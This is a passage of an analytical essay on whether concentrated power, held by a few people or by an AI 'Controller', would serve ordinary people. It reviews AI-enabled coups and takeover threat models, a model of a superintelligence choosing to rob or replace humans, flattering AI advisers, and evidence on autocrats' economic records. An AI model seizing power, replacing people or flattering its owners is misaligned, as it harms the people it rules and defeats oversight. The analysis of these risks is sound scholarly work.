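The discussion so far has assumed that the ruler's position is secure from the start. In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, considers how a few people might reach that position. Large projects have always needed many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. Anyone planning something most people find abhorrent has had to persuade many of them to help, but a small group with a large enough AI workforce might not need to. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar adds that labour gives even poor people some leverage, because someone who locks them up still can't use their ability to work without them.

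Hadshar describes three routes to extreme concentration of power. The first is a power grab, in which a small group uses AI systems to take over a government or another institution without the many human supporters it would once have needed. The second is economic, since the owners of AI could become so rich that they can sway or bypass governments, which may come to depend on them for revenue. The third is epistemic interference, which weakens people's ability to understand what is happening and organise against it. Events may move too fast to follow, or the AI systems that people ask for advice may favour the companies that built them.

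She expects these to work together, since wealth buys influence over what people hear, and confused people are less likely to stop a power grab. In one of her examples, Americans still vote, but candidates compete mainly to offer the most generous payments. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and where the country invests, and the public, which is getting richer, goes along with it. In the terms used here, the oligarchs are the Controller, although the voters are still in charge under the constitution.

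In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue that AGI could upset free societies by making the state either too strong or too weak. They borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who hold that a society is free only while the state is strong enough to keep order and the people are strong enough to restrain it. AGI could give the state so much surveillance power that nobody can restrain it, or give companies and private groups so much power that the state can no longer govern them.

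Bullock and colleagues think the balance of power between rulers and ruled depends partly on technology. They cite research arguing that factory work made mass protest both more likely and harder to suppress, which strengthened ordinary people against autocratic elites. Democratic governments responded to such movements with social security and collective bargaining. If that is right, a country could lose some of its freedom when factories no longer need workers, even if nobody in government values that freedom less. But Bullock and colleagues do not treat despotism as inevitable, because AI could also help citizens organise and bargain.

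### Secure rulers, cheap generosity and dispersed power

Hadshar herself gives some reasons why people might still fare well under concentrated power, though she does not find them very convincing. One is that autocrats often repress people because they fear losing power. A ruler who could never lose it would gain nothing by torturing dissidents or banning newspapers, and might do so only out of spite or fanaticism.

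This is plausible for a ruler whose power is already secure, but it applies less to one who is still securing it. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025), a survey of research, reports a model by Acemoglu and others in which automation and repression each make the other more worthwhile. Olson's account suggests one reason. A ruler who jails workers loses their output, but loses less if machines can replace them. Security also removes some of a ruler's reasons for kindness. If Eibl and Hertog are right about Oman, a sultan with nothing to fear would have had less reason to censor his critics but also less reason to build clinics.

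Another reason for hope is that generosity takes a smaller share of a richer ruler's income. The health programme that costs 10 would take two fifths of the income of an autocrat who has 25. If machines raised that income to 2,500, the programme would take 0.4 percent, and an autocrat with even a little goodwill might pay for it. Drago and Laine accept that abundance would give people some protection, but they argue that greed and competition have no natural limit. Olson's autocrats could always spend more on palaces or wars. In her interview, Hadshar points out that rich countries today let people in poor countries starve, although preventing it would cost them relatively little.

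Rivalry makes this worse, because a state that uses land and energy to support its people has less left for keeping up with its enemies. A singleton would not face that pressure, so the reply about abundance is most convincing for a Controller that has no rivals and at least some concern for people. Such a Controller would also be the hardest to correct if it stopped caring about them.

Finally, power may stay dispersed. Hadshar suggests that AI might turn out less powerful than many expect, that competitors might keep catching up with the leader, and that voters, journalists and existing elites would have reasons to resist a takeover. Drago and Laine also expect several powerful actors instead of one. Olson thought democracy arises where nobody is strong enough to subdue everyone else, as in England after the seventeenth-century civil wars, when the rival groups settled for a parliament,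 independent courts and a bill of rights.

But England's new parliament gave the vote to only a small part of the population. Olson explains that other groups won it later because existing voters profited from dealing with them and would have found them hard to suppress. If power in the age of AI were dispersed among twenty companies and governments, they might restrain each other as those English factions did. Everyone else would still need something to offer these companies and governments or some way to put pressure on them, so ordinary people would be much better protected if they held some of the power themselves.

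### An AI autocrat that still needs people

The most optimistic use of Olson's model concerns a superintelligence that does not care about people. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, first posted in November 2025, Thompson (2026) imagines one that wants zinc and can either buy it from people or steal it. If governments have the power and resources to punish theft severely enough, it will buy. If it is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can move some of their mines to a rival's territory, which gives it a reason to take less. Even a superintelligence with no rivals will tax people instead of robbing them if it is patient.

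Let *S* be what it gets by taking everything this year, *s* what it gets in each later year from people who no longer bother to produce much, and *T* what it gets every year by taxing them. Let δ be the value it puts today on one unit of zinc next year. It will tax people if

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

If *S* is 100, *s* is 10 and *T* is 40, taxing is better when δ is at least two thirds. With δ at 0.9, all future taxes are worth 400 today, while robbery is worth 190. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. Thompson also warns that making AI systems short-sighted for safety could make a powerful one more predatory.

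Thompson also considers a system that gets only one chance to take anything. People could produce just enough zinc for themselves, leaving nothing worth stealing. If the system wanted more, it would have to pay them in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if the system is impatient and people have no way to punish it and nowhere to flee.

But the model assumes people remain useful. In the formula, the system gets little after a robbery because it has to wait for discouraged people to produce zinc. Suppose it puts its own machines to work on the land instead and gets 50 a year. The condition becomes 50δ ≥ 60, which no amount of patience can satisfy, because δ would have to be at least 1.2 and it must be less than 1. With δ at 0.9, taking everything and replacing the people is worth 550, compared with 400 for taxing them, and a more patient system would gain even more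 by replacing them.

Thompson defends the assumption with the principle of comparative advantage. Even if an AI system were better than people at mining zinc, it might leave the mining to them and use its computers for something more valuable, such as designing spacecraft. This argument works while computers and machines are scarce, but less well if the system can build another mining robot for less than it costs to keep a miner alive. Drago and Laine report a related argument from the researcher Matthew Barnett that people have a biological minimum wage, because they have to eat, while machines can work for less. After farmers bought tractors, they could still have found some work for horses, but they stopped keeping most of them because the work was not worth the feed.

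If people were no longer useful to AI systems, several of Thompson's protections would weaken at once. Rival systems would have no reason to compete for people who produced nothing they wanted, and people could not bargain by refusing to work. Only the power to punish would remain, and Thompson's harder cases assume that people have lost it. Thompson also discusses a self-sufficient system that ignores people's resources but harms them as a side effect. He suggests that people might pay it to stop, but it is hard to see what they could offer a system that needs nothing from them.

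Even while people are useful, this kind of ruler gives them much less than the good despot promises. Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery and finds that a patient owner would give slaves food, healthcare and education if doing so raised their long-run output. Someone too old or ill to work would have no claim on such an owner.

A benevolent Controller would look after that person anyway, and would pay for the health programme even at a loss. A king whose benevolence faded still needed farmers and soldiers, which gave him some reason to treat them tolerably. An AI Controller that could do without human labour would not have that reason, and neither would a few people who controlled such systems. If the ruled also had no power over these rulers, they would depend almost entirely on the rulers' good character.

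## Whether one holder of power would have good enough values

A ruler of good character may still be wrong about what is good for people. A king might love his subjects and still spend thirty years forcing them into the wrong church. The values premise can hold despite such a mistake only if something corrects it. A Controller's subjects cannot force it to change course, and a singleton has no neighbours to learn from, so the ruler would have to do much of the correcting itself, by reconsidering its views.

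### The case that secure power improves people

An essay on the online forum LessWrong, Seth Herd's *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), is unusually hopeful about those second thoughts. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) Herd imagines one person who controls an obedient superintelligence and has no rivals. He accepts that powerful people in history have often become worse, but he blames the struggle for power and the fear of losing it. His argument has five premises:

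1. Most people wish others more good than harm.
2. Circumstances shape how people act and, over the years, what sort of people they become. Rivalry and fear make them worse, and safety makes them better.
3. Someone with a loyal superintelligence and no rivals would be safer than any ruler has ever been.
4. This person could be generous at almost no cost, and could learn the truth about anything by asking.
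5. The person would go on reflecting for decades or centuries, because committing to a fixed set of values would mean giving up some freedom.

Herd concludes that secure power "probably purifies" whoever holds it. He gives a 90 to 99 percent chance of good to very good outcomes if one person holds that power for as long as they want, and a 1 to 10 percent chance that the person is cruel enough to make the future horrible. These figures are his own judgement, not derived from data, and he says his uncertainty is large. He counts an outcome as good if the people living in it and most thoughtful people today would approve of it. The imagined country without poverty would probably be a success by that standard, so his figures do not measure whether its people lose anything by having no say.

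Herd argues that ignorance and greed caused most of the suffering under past dictators, and that neither would be a problem for a ruler with a superintelligence. His examples include the false meat deliveries in Ryazan and Russian serfdom. He thinks nobles were usually selfish and seldom sadistic, and took the most from their serfs when they faced ruin themselves, though he admits that all he knows about serfdom comes from asking two AI models. One reader replied that hurting others for a small gain is ordinary wickedness, and that good people are tempted too but don't do it. Herd answered that a ruler who could already have anything would gain nothing by hurting people.

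That answer is convincing about food and land, but less so about admiration, which a superintelligence cannot manufacture in the same way. Another reader pointed out that many people today are physically safe and still worry about what others think of them. Herd agreed that this was a concern. He hopes a ruler who wants to be loved would try to deserve it, but such a ruler could also silence people who laugh at him.

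Herd does not recommend giving anyone this much power. He would rather nobody built such a system until people understood it better. He defends having a single ruler mainly because he thinks it would be less dangerous than having many people own AI that can invent new weapons.

### Leopold II and the yes-man machine

A forum member who writes as cousin_it argued the other side. The two men spent about a month revising their statements in response to each other, then published both as *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one…* (2026).

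cousin_it's main historical example is King Leopold II, who treated the Belgians well and the Congolese horribly. Since the same man ruled both, his character alone cannot explain the difference, and cousin_it thinks it came mostly from how much more power he had over the Congolese. Herd blames the rubber trade. Leopold had both more power and more to gain in the Congo, so the example cannot show which mattered more. cousin_it therefore adds a case in which the powerful did not need anyone's labour, the treatment of Native Americans by the early United States. Herd replies that settlers wanted their land, and that a ruler with a superintelligence could get resources elsewhere. Even so, cousin_it argues, a ruler with room to spare might not spend it on us. He could create new beings that he liked better.

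Another objection is stronger because it holds even if Herd is right about goodwill. A ruler could sincerely want to help everyone but have a mistaken ideology or religion. cousin_it suggests that such a ruler might put gay people through conversion therapy or try to create a "New Soviet Man". Herd's first four premises could all be true of this ruler. Only further reflection would stop him, and Herd expects an honest AI adviser to help him reflect.

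cousin_it doubts that a ruler would accept such an adviser, since rulers have always preferred yes-men. As evidence he cites the American government's demand that the AI company Anthropic not restrict how officials use its system. But a machine could obey every order and still give honest answers, so a dislike of machines that refuse is not quite a taste for flattery. Herd thinks a superintelligence would flatter its owner only if asked to, and that the owner would remember having asked. This is a real difference from a royal court, where flattery starts without an order. But Herd concedes in a footnote that leaders tend to collect flatterers, and that a ruler who found some questions painful might well tell the AI to go easier on him.

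A ruler might also never ask the hard questions. One reader of the debate wrote that people often improve because something in their lives hurts, and that a superintelligence could supply endless distractions. The reader thought Herd was treating the ruler as someone with a small chance each day of asking for moral guidance. A daily chance of 1 in 10,000 adds up to about 97 percent over a hundred years. But on any of those days the ruler might instead ask the AI to make him perfectly content, and lose all interest in guidance. If both requests are equally likely, the chance that he ever asks for guidance is only about 50 percent, however long he lives.

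Herd replied that the ruler would not have to change, because anyone who wishes people slightly more good than harm could tell the AI to make their lives better. This is easier to believe than the claim that power makes people better, but it leaves the ruler's values uncorrected. Somebody still has to decide what a better life is. If the ruler decides, his mistakes remain, and if he leaves it to the AI, people will live by whatever values its developers gave it.

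### What experiments on power have found

Psychologists have studied how power affects people, but never power on this scale. According to one influential theory, power draws people's attention to rewards and loosens their inhibitions, while a lack of power makes them watchful and cautious. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis led by the management researcher Tyler Sabey, tested the theory on 813 samples with nearly 270,000 participants and found good support for it. Power affected behaviour mostly through people's feelings and less through their thinking.

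Loosened inhibitions can lead people to behave better or worse. In *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026), Sabey reports that powerful people were more likely to help others and speak up, but also more likely to be aggressive, take risks and sexually harass people. If power magnifies people's existing traits, it might make a kind ruler kinder, as Herd hopes, but it might also make a cruel ruler crueller.

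On average the two effects may roughly cancel, at least for brief feelings of power. Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, combined 48 papers in which experimenters made a total of 14,871 participants briefly feel powerful or powerless. They found no significant overall effect on how much people helped others, though the effect varied with how visible the helping was to other people.

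The evidence gives less support to Herd's central claim, which is about secure power. In an experiment reported in *Analysis of the Reverse Impact upon Power Effect* (2022), some participants divided money and others received it. In the first round nobody could change roles, and the people dividing the money took more risks and favoured themselves more than the recipients did. Before the second round, the experimenters warned them that anyone who did the job badly would swap places with a recipient, and the pattern reversed. Other psychologists have also found that powerful people behave less ethically than powerless people when their position is secure, but not when they might lose it.

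Herd could answer that losing a role in a game is nothing like the danger kings faced. In one two-person task, people in charge who might lose their position did show bodily signs of feeling threatened. But the warning in the money experiment also made people answerable for how they used their power. The risk of removal gives rulers a reason to behave as well as a reason to be afraid. A ruler whom nobody can remove loses both, and Herd counts only the benefit of losing the fear.

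Starting with an honest person may not be enough either. An experiment by John Antonakis and colleagues suggests that good character does not fully protect people from the effects of power (reported by the news site PsyPost in *Power can corrupt even the honest, study finds*, 2014).

All these experiments involve small stakes and short periods, so they don't show what someone would be like after a century of unlimited power. Herd is right that no historical ruler has been in that position. But the studies that come closest to testing his claim are mostly evidence against it, so a confidence of at least 90 percent is very hard to justify.

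### Who would get the power

The research group Forethought expects in *AI-enabled coups* that the people most likely to seize power with AI are leaders of advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials. These people would already have won one competition for power, so they would not be a random sample of the population. Psychologists have found that people with dominant personalities, who get their way by being forceful, cheat more than others and are overrepresented in senior jobs. Part of the link between power and dishonesty may therefore exist because people who are more dishonest are more likely to gain power, whether or not power also changes them.

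Herd accepts some of this. He guesses that less than 1 percent of people are plainly sadistic towards most others, but says that such people are overrepresented in positions of power. Suppose that 1 percent of people are sadists and that a sadist is five times as likely as anyone else to win the contest. Then the chance that a sadist wins is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.99), or about 5 percent. This is in the middle of Herd's range for a horrible outcome, but it covers only sadists, not rulers who mean well and are wrong.

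The psychological evidence does not apply directly to an AI Controller that rules in its own right. It would enjoy power only if its training had led it to. But its idea of the good would also come from its training, so its subjects would depend on what the developers chose and on whether the training worked. Even a human ruler could end up with the developers' values by relying on an AI adviser. One reader of the debate observed that such an adviser might lead its owner towards utilitarianism, Confucianism or Scientology, depending on how its developers had built it.

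### Why reflection may not lead people to the same place

If careful thought led everyone to the right values, it would not matter much who ruled, as long as the ruler thought for long enough. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, reports that a surprising number of readers of earlier drafts believed something like this. They thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what makes the future valuable and then bringing it about.

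To secure good outcomes, a dictator would have to find the right values and also want to act on them. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the second condition with a woman named Alice, who helps the poor and believes this is the best thing she can do. If she learned that something else was better, she might switch to it because she wants to do whatever is best, or she might carry on because she cares specifically about helping the poor. Many rulers are probably like the Alice who carries on, in that they have particular causes and want help with those.

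Moorhouse and MacAskill think the wide agreement people seem to have today is a poor guide to what they would agree on later. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people with very different ideals all want more of them. Two rulers might both begin by curing diseases and ending poverty. If one then aimed at pleasure and the other at satisfying people's preferences, advanced technology would let each pursue that aim much further. The first might create a state of bliss in which people had hardly any preferences left, which the second would consider a disaster. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the rulers to two people who set out from the same spot and must still be close together after ten metres, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

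Some of today's agreement also comes from outside pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after heavy pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. A Controller would not face that kind of pressure.

Past moral progress is also weaker evidence than it looks. People today judge history by modern values, so it naturally seems to have moved in the right direction. And much of the progress happened because mistreated groups argued, protested and went on strike. Moorhouse and MacAskill use this to explain why progress may not extend to chickens, which cannot protest, or to digital minds, which somebody might design never to complain. This way of correcting a society's values is also much weaker under a good despot if his subjects can complain but have no power to make him listen.

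Superintelligent advice would remove many factual and logical errors, and with them some moral disagreements. But today's politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, not whether it is wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill also give a more sympathetic example of someone not doing what reflection would recommend. Suppose you want to buy your partner a birthday present, but suspect that after many years of ethical reflection you would spend the money on strangers instead. Most people would still buy the present. A ruler might likewise keep favoring a religion or nation, even while suspecting that reflection would change their mind.

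Great wealth also doesn't reliably make people generous. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the total wealth of the world's billionaires at about $16 trillion. At a 5 percent return, that yields $800 billion a year, of which billionaires give away about $50 billion, or 6 percent. Billionaires still compete with one another, so Herd could say that they are not secure enough to count. But even a secure ruler who wishes everyone well might want to own galaxies as collector's items, or prefer building more shrines to himself to building more hospitals.

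The last part of the argument depends on what morality is. According to moral realism, some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them. A superintelligence might discover these truths, but Moorhouse and MacAskill expect many people to find them strange, even alien, and so not want to follow them. If believing a moral truth automatically gave people a motive to act on it, a ruler who liked his life as it was might choose not to learn what those truths are.

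If there are no such truths, reflection can only develop the values a person starts with, using whatever methods of thinking that person prefers. Different people would then have little reason to end up with the same values. Even two utilitarians who both wanted as much happiness as possible could disagree about which experiences are happiest and which kinds of mind should have them. So even if most rulers became rough libertarian utilitarians, as Herd predicts, they could still disagree about a lot.

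Moorhouse and MacAskill set a very high standard, however. They ask about futures that achieve most of the possible value, and they think only a narrow range of futures would qualify. MacAskill estimates that, if humanity survives, the future's expected value is 5 to 10 percent of what it could be. A ruler could fall far short of the best possible use of the galaxies and still give everyone on Earth a long, free and comfortable life. Someone satisfied with that can accept the argument and still think that many rulers' values would be good enough. The danger for ordinary people comes from rulers whose mistakes affect life on Earth, such as the one who believes in conversion therapy.

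### A model of moral diversity

Moorhouse and MacAskill see more hope in trade than in agreement. A multimillionaire who wanted every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait could buy most of them with a tiny share of the world's wealth, because few other people want them as much. Similarly, people with ordinary ideas of a good life might take the Milky Way and leave the distant galaxies to a small group with more demanding ideals. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. But this works only if someone with the right ideals has something to trade, and concentrated power makes that less likely.

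Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* turns this idea into a simple model in which three types of people with power bid for the resources of space. "Bodhisattvas", named after the Buddhist figures who devote themselves to others, want to use as much of the universe as possible in the best way. "Rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible, such as keeping space untouched. "Easygoers", by far the most common type, want a pleasant life nearby and do not care about distant galaxies. In the model, the value of the future equals the bodhisattvas' share of the resources that they and the rivals divide.

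Let *p* be the proportion of people who are bodhisattvas, *q* the proportion who are rivals, and *N* the number of people with power. The chance that at least one of the *N* is a bodhisattva or a rival is 1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)ᴺ. When there is at least one, the bodhisattvas' expected share is *p*/(*p* + *q*). The expected value of the future is therefore

*p*/(*p* + *q*) × (1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)ᴺ).

In Forethought's main example, 1 person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and another 1 in 10,000 is a rival, so this becomes ½ × (1 − 0.9998ᴺ).

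Forethought then adds "destroyers", who would ruin everything if they had the power, for instance by setting off a physical process that destroys the universe. One destroyer with power reduces the value to zero. If *d* is the proportion of destroyers, the expected value in this example is ½ × ((1 − *d*)ᴺ − (1 − *d* − 0.0002)ᴺ). The last column of the table uses a *d* of 1 in a million, which is within the range Forethought considers.

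| People with power | Expected value without destroyers | Expected value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 10,000,000 | 50% | about 0% |

At first, adding people raises the chance that at least one of them is a bodhisattva. Once one is almost certain, adding more does not change the expected share but still raises the chance of a destroyer. The last column therefore peaks at about 48 percent, with roughly 27,000 people in power, and then falls.

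Forethought's estimates allow for a wide range of proportions. It concludes that the best number is between about 10,000 and 1,000,000, and suspects that factors outside the model would raise it. It also thinks a lone destroyer probably could not do so much damage, because others would see the danger and prevent it.

The result depends heavily on how common bodhisattvas are, and Forethought's estimates run from 1 person in 4 to 1 in a million. At 1 in 4, a single randomly chosen ruler would have a 25 percent chance of being one, and concentrating power would lose much less value. The proportion of rivals matters too. If they make up 1 percent of people and bodhisattvas 0.01 percent, the expected value never rises much above 1 percent, and sharing power among a few hundred people is enough to get most of that.

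Several people with power can also pay for things that none of them would pay for alone. Suppose each person values a unit of spending on a private project at 1, and a unit spent on some common good at only 0.001. A single ruler with these preferences would spend everything on the private project. But if 2,000 such people agreed to contribute one unit each, each would give up 1 and gain 2,000 × 0.001, or 2. The agreement is worthwhile for any group of more than 1,000. This is a serious difficulty for Herd's claim that slight goodwill is enough, because it is enough for a single ruler only if each further unit he spends on his private projects gives him less satisfaction than the last.

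Finally, people with power might improve one another's values by arguing, since equals don't depend on each other the way a dictator's friends depend on him. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from moving from one ruler to between ten and a hundred, as long as they talk to each other instead of to flattering machines. A larger group is also more likely to include somebody who will defend a rare but important idea. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), reports a similar argument by Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen that society benefits when some people develop unusual moral visions, because a few of these turn out to be advances, as the ideas of the first opponents of slavery did.

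Increasing the number of powerful people has a drawback that the model leaves out, because people who can trade can also threaten each other. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice could threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gave her what she wanted. Nobody can blackmail a ruler who has no rivals, which is an advantage of having a single ruler.

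### Ten thousand rulers and everyone else

The model assumes that some moral view is correct, but a reader who doubts this can still use the model. Forethought defines the correct view as the one its author would endorse after reflection, and readers can substitute their own considered values. Readers with different values will then disagree about who is a bodhisattva and who is a rival, but when the two types are equally rare, having more people in power improves the prospects of both.

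The assumption of a random draw is harder to fix. The model treats people with power as if they differed as much as any two people on Earth. A thousand employees of one AI company would differ much less, and might be little more diverse than a few dozen strangers. Herd also thinks a small cooperative group would be safer than one person, because its members would outvote each other's worst wishes. If each of five rulers independently had a 5 percent chance of being a sadist, the chance of a sadistic majority would be only about 0.1 percent. But people who seize power together usually choose each other, so their characters would not be independent.

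An AI Controller would count as one holder of power, even if it ran as a million identical copies. Its developers would not be drawing its values at random, so their chance of giving it good enough values might be much better than 1 in 10,000. But to improve the odds on purpose, they would have to know which values to aim for, or how to build a system that would find them. They could also try to make it give weight to many different moral views, which would build some of the diversity into the AI itself, but they would still decide how much weight each view got.

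Even if every number in the model were right, it would not show that everyone should take part in government. A ruling class of ten thousand people drawn by lot, about one in 800,000 of the world's population, would produce most of the benefit in the model while everyone else still had no say. Forethought deliberately leaves fairness out of the calculation, and the model's value comes mostly from distant galaxies, not from how the excluded people live.

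The fall in the last column applies to power that each person can use alone, such as owning an AI system that can build new weapons. It is not an argument against giving everyone a vote either, because one voter in an election of millions cannot destroy anything. But votes may not bring the benefits of trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a majority can ban something a minority values highly, even if the majority hardly cares about it. Herd himself says that a small group in control of a superintelligence would be much better if the public directed it through a democratic process.

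People outside the ruling class could still argue for neglected values, but Forethought doubts that they would do it as well as people with power. Those outsiders might lack the AI systems needed to develop their ideas, or depend too much on the rulers' goodwill to press an unwelcome point. The rulers might also not take them seriously, as Mill suspected Parliament did not take the strikers seriously.

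## How countries have fared under autocrats

Doubts about a ruler's knowledge, motives and values are reasons to expect bad outcomes, and researchers can test that expectation because many countries have had rulers whom nobody could vote out. Most researchers have looked at economic growth, because income figures exist for most countries since about 1950 and for some since the nineteenth century. Growth is a narrow measure of how well people live, but it is what defenders of strong rulers most often promise.

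### When a ruler dies in office

Simply comparing growth under different rulers is misleading, because growth also affects who rules. A recession can bring down a government, and a boom can keep a bad one in power. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accident, since the timing of these deaths is unrelated to the state of the economy. Among 1,108 leaders in 130 countries since 1945, they found 57 such deaths with good enough growth figures. They left out assassinations, which may well have economic causes.

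Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before each leader's death with average growth in the five years after. Growth changed more around these deaths than at other times, which suggests that leaders affect it. The variance of the changes was 31 percent higher than normal, and 62 percent higher when the leader who died was an autocrat. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Jones and Olken estimate that replacing an average autocrat with one better than about five in six autocrats would raise annual growth by 2.1 percentage points. Leaders' deaths had the strongest effect in autocracies without political parties or a legislature.

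China's income per person grew by 1.7 percent a year under Mao and by 5.9 percent a year after he died. In Mozambique, income shrank by 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel, who had nationalised all private land, and grew by 2.4 percent a year after his death in an air crash. But growth fell after other leaders died, and the average change across all 57 deaths was almost zero. Neither a leader's age nor his time in office predicted whether growth would rise or fall, so the data do not show that rulers steadily get better or worse the longer they hold power.

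Absolute power therefore seems to increase the effect of a ruler's qualities, good or bad. This is some evidence that a very good autocrat could do more good than a very good president, and equally that a bad autocrat could do more harm than a bad president. The study doesn't show whether these countries would have grown faster as democracies, because other autocrats succeeded most of those who died.

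### How much growth a leader can take credit for

To benefit from a good autocrat, a country would have to recognise one. *Benevolent Autocrats* (Easterly 2011) shows how easily luck can be mistaken for good leadership. In data collected by Jones and Olken, the standard deviation of average growth across autocrats was 3.3 percentage points. Easterly simulated countries where leaders had no effect on growth but incomes fluctuated as erratically as in real autocracies, and the standard deviation was still 2.9 points. Most rulers are in office for only a few years, so a run of good harvests or high oil prices can make them look skilled regardless of their ability.

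Fast growth also tends to slow down. Easterly found that after the leaders in the Jones and Olken study died, a country growing 3 percentage points faster than the world average in the first five years was typically only about 1 point ahead in the next five.

With Steven Pennings, Easterly later tried to estimate the contribution of each leader separately. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, borrowed a method that economists use to judge schoolteachers by their pupils' test scores. They took growth during a leader's time in office, subtracted what was normal for the region in those years, and made an allowance for how the country did under its other leaders. They then gave the leader credit for only part of what was left. If we ignore lasting differences between countries, that part is

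σ²/(σ² + *s*²/*T*),

where σ measures how much leaders really differ, *s* measures the random ups and downs from year to year, and *T* is the number of years in office. For autocracies, they put σ at 1.35 percentage points and *s* at about 5. Suppose a country grows 3 points faster than expected. After five years, its autocrat gets credit for 27 percent of this, or 0.8 points, with a margin of error of 2.3 points either way. After thirty years he gets credit for 69 percent, or 2.1 points, with a margin of 1.5. Only the second autocrat has clearly done any good.

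Easterly and Pennings could assess 646 leaders, and only 44 had an effect on growth that they could distinguish from zero, 26 of them good and 18 bad. Established democracies supplied 27 percent of all the leaders and 42 percent of the 26 good ones. Deng Xiaoping, perhaps the most praised autocrat of the century, is not among the 44, because China's growth was very erratic and was also high under most of its other leaders. Oddly, the method puts Dwight Eisenhower among the 18 bad leaders, partly because America grew more slowly in the 1950s than a Europe recovering from war. It also understates the effect of leaders whose reforms raise growth under their successors, as Easterly and Pennings admit in Deng's case.

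Seretse Khama tops the list, with credit for 3.25 points a year. He was Botswana's first president, from independence in 1966 until his death in 1980. Easterly and Pennings group Botswana with the autocracies because its average democracy score falls below their high cut-off. But Khama won competitive elections, and voters could have removed him.

### Good and bad autocrats since 1858

Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, tested whether successful autocrats are more common than chance would produce. They covered 133 countries from 1858 to 2010 and deliberately credited each leader with all the growth during his time in office. By chance alone, 2.5 percent of autocrats should have growth significantly above the world average and another 2.5 percent significantly below it. The actual figures were 3.3 percent and 6.8 percent. In a group of 600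 autocrats, chance would produce about 15 of each kind, while these rates would produce about 20 with high growth and 41 with low growth. The five extra high-growth autocrats are too few to mean much.

Some of this imbalance may have causes other than the rulers. Autocracies have more wars and depend more on exports such as oil, and a comparison with the world average does not separate the effects of these from the effects of the ruler. Rizio and Skali therefore also compared growth just before and just after these leaders took power. Growth fell when the bad autocrats took power, but this is partly because the researchers had selected them for low growth. Selecting the good autocrats for high growth should likewise have produced a rise when they took power, but the researchers found none. Most of the good autocrats seem to have taken over economies that were already doing well.

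This is strong evidence that good autocrats are rare, but not that none exist. Growth is so erratic that, by Easterly and Pennings's calculations, most rulers who added a percentage point to annual growth would fail the test.

### Democracy, personal rule and the regimes in between

Other research compares systems of government instead of individual rulers. The best-known study, *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019) by Daron Acemoglu and three colleagues, followed countries from 1960 to 2010. Dictatorships often fall during economic crises, so a new democracy may grow quickly only because the crisis is over. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore compared countries whose incomes had followed similar paths before some became democracies. They also used regional waves of democratisation, which affect a country's politics for reasons outside its own economy. They concluded that becoming a democracy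 eventually raises income per person by about 20 percent.

Two newer studies use a similar method but distinguish between types of autocracy. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) separates personalist autocracies, where one person or a small elite holds power, from institutionalised ones, where a party, an army command or a legislature restrains the leader. Mobutu's Zaire and Saddam Hussein's Iraq were personalist, while Mexico under its long-ruling party was institutionalised. Between 1961 and 2010, income per person grew by an average of 2.4 percent a year in democracies, 2.3 percent in institutionalised autocracies and 1.4 percent in personalist ones. An extra percentage point of growth a year makes a country 64 percent richer after fifty years than it would otherwise have been.

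When Blattman and colleagues controlled for each country's earlier growth, institutionalised autocracies still did no worse than democracies. A change from democracy to personalist rule went with a loss of about 1 percent of income in the first year alone, but only on two of their six measures of personal rule. One of the two reflects how many offices the ruler holds and how free he is of his party and army, and the other counts the branches of government that can block a decision. The other four measures showed no clear loss. The six measures match each other poorly and differ even on whether Mao's China was a personalist regime, so the link between personalist rule and lost income is plausible but not yet firmly established.

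*The Political U* (Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio, 2026) compares about 170 countries from 1960 to 2024 and finds that hybrid regimes did worse economically than either democracies or autocracies. A hybrid regime might hold real elections but harass the opposition, or have a parliament that cannot control the president. In the paper's preferred estimate, a hybrid regime that became a lasting democracy would eventually be 24 percent richer than if it had stayed hybrid, and one that became a lasting autocracy would be 18 percent richer. The margins of error are too wide to say which of the two is better, and with another statistical method the gain from autocracy fell to 8 percent and could have been due to chance. Countries that left autocracy gained if they reached full democracy within five years and lost if they remained hybrid.

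Campos and colleagues explain the result partly with the work of McGuire and Olson. In a hybrid regime, several groups are strong enough to take what they can, but none has a large enough share in the economy to care about the damage. This also helps explain why earlier studies disagreed, since most counted hybrids as autocracies. Blattman and colleagues found that on some measures the penalty for autocracy shrinks when they leave hybrids out. They also found that personal rule differs from being halfway to democracy, so both studies could be right.

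This evidence supports the case for a good despot more than an admirer of democracy might expect, because stable autocracies with a strong ruling party seem to make people about as rich as democracies do. But the leader of such a party has colleagues who can block him and sometimes replace him. These results would apply to a Controller if it were a whole party. A single person or AI system that answered to nobody would be more like the personalist rulers, whose record is worse.

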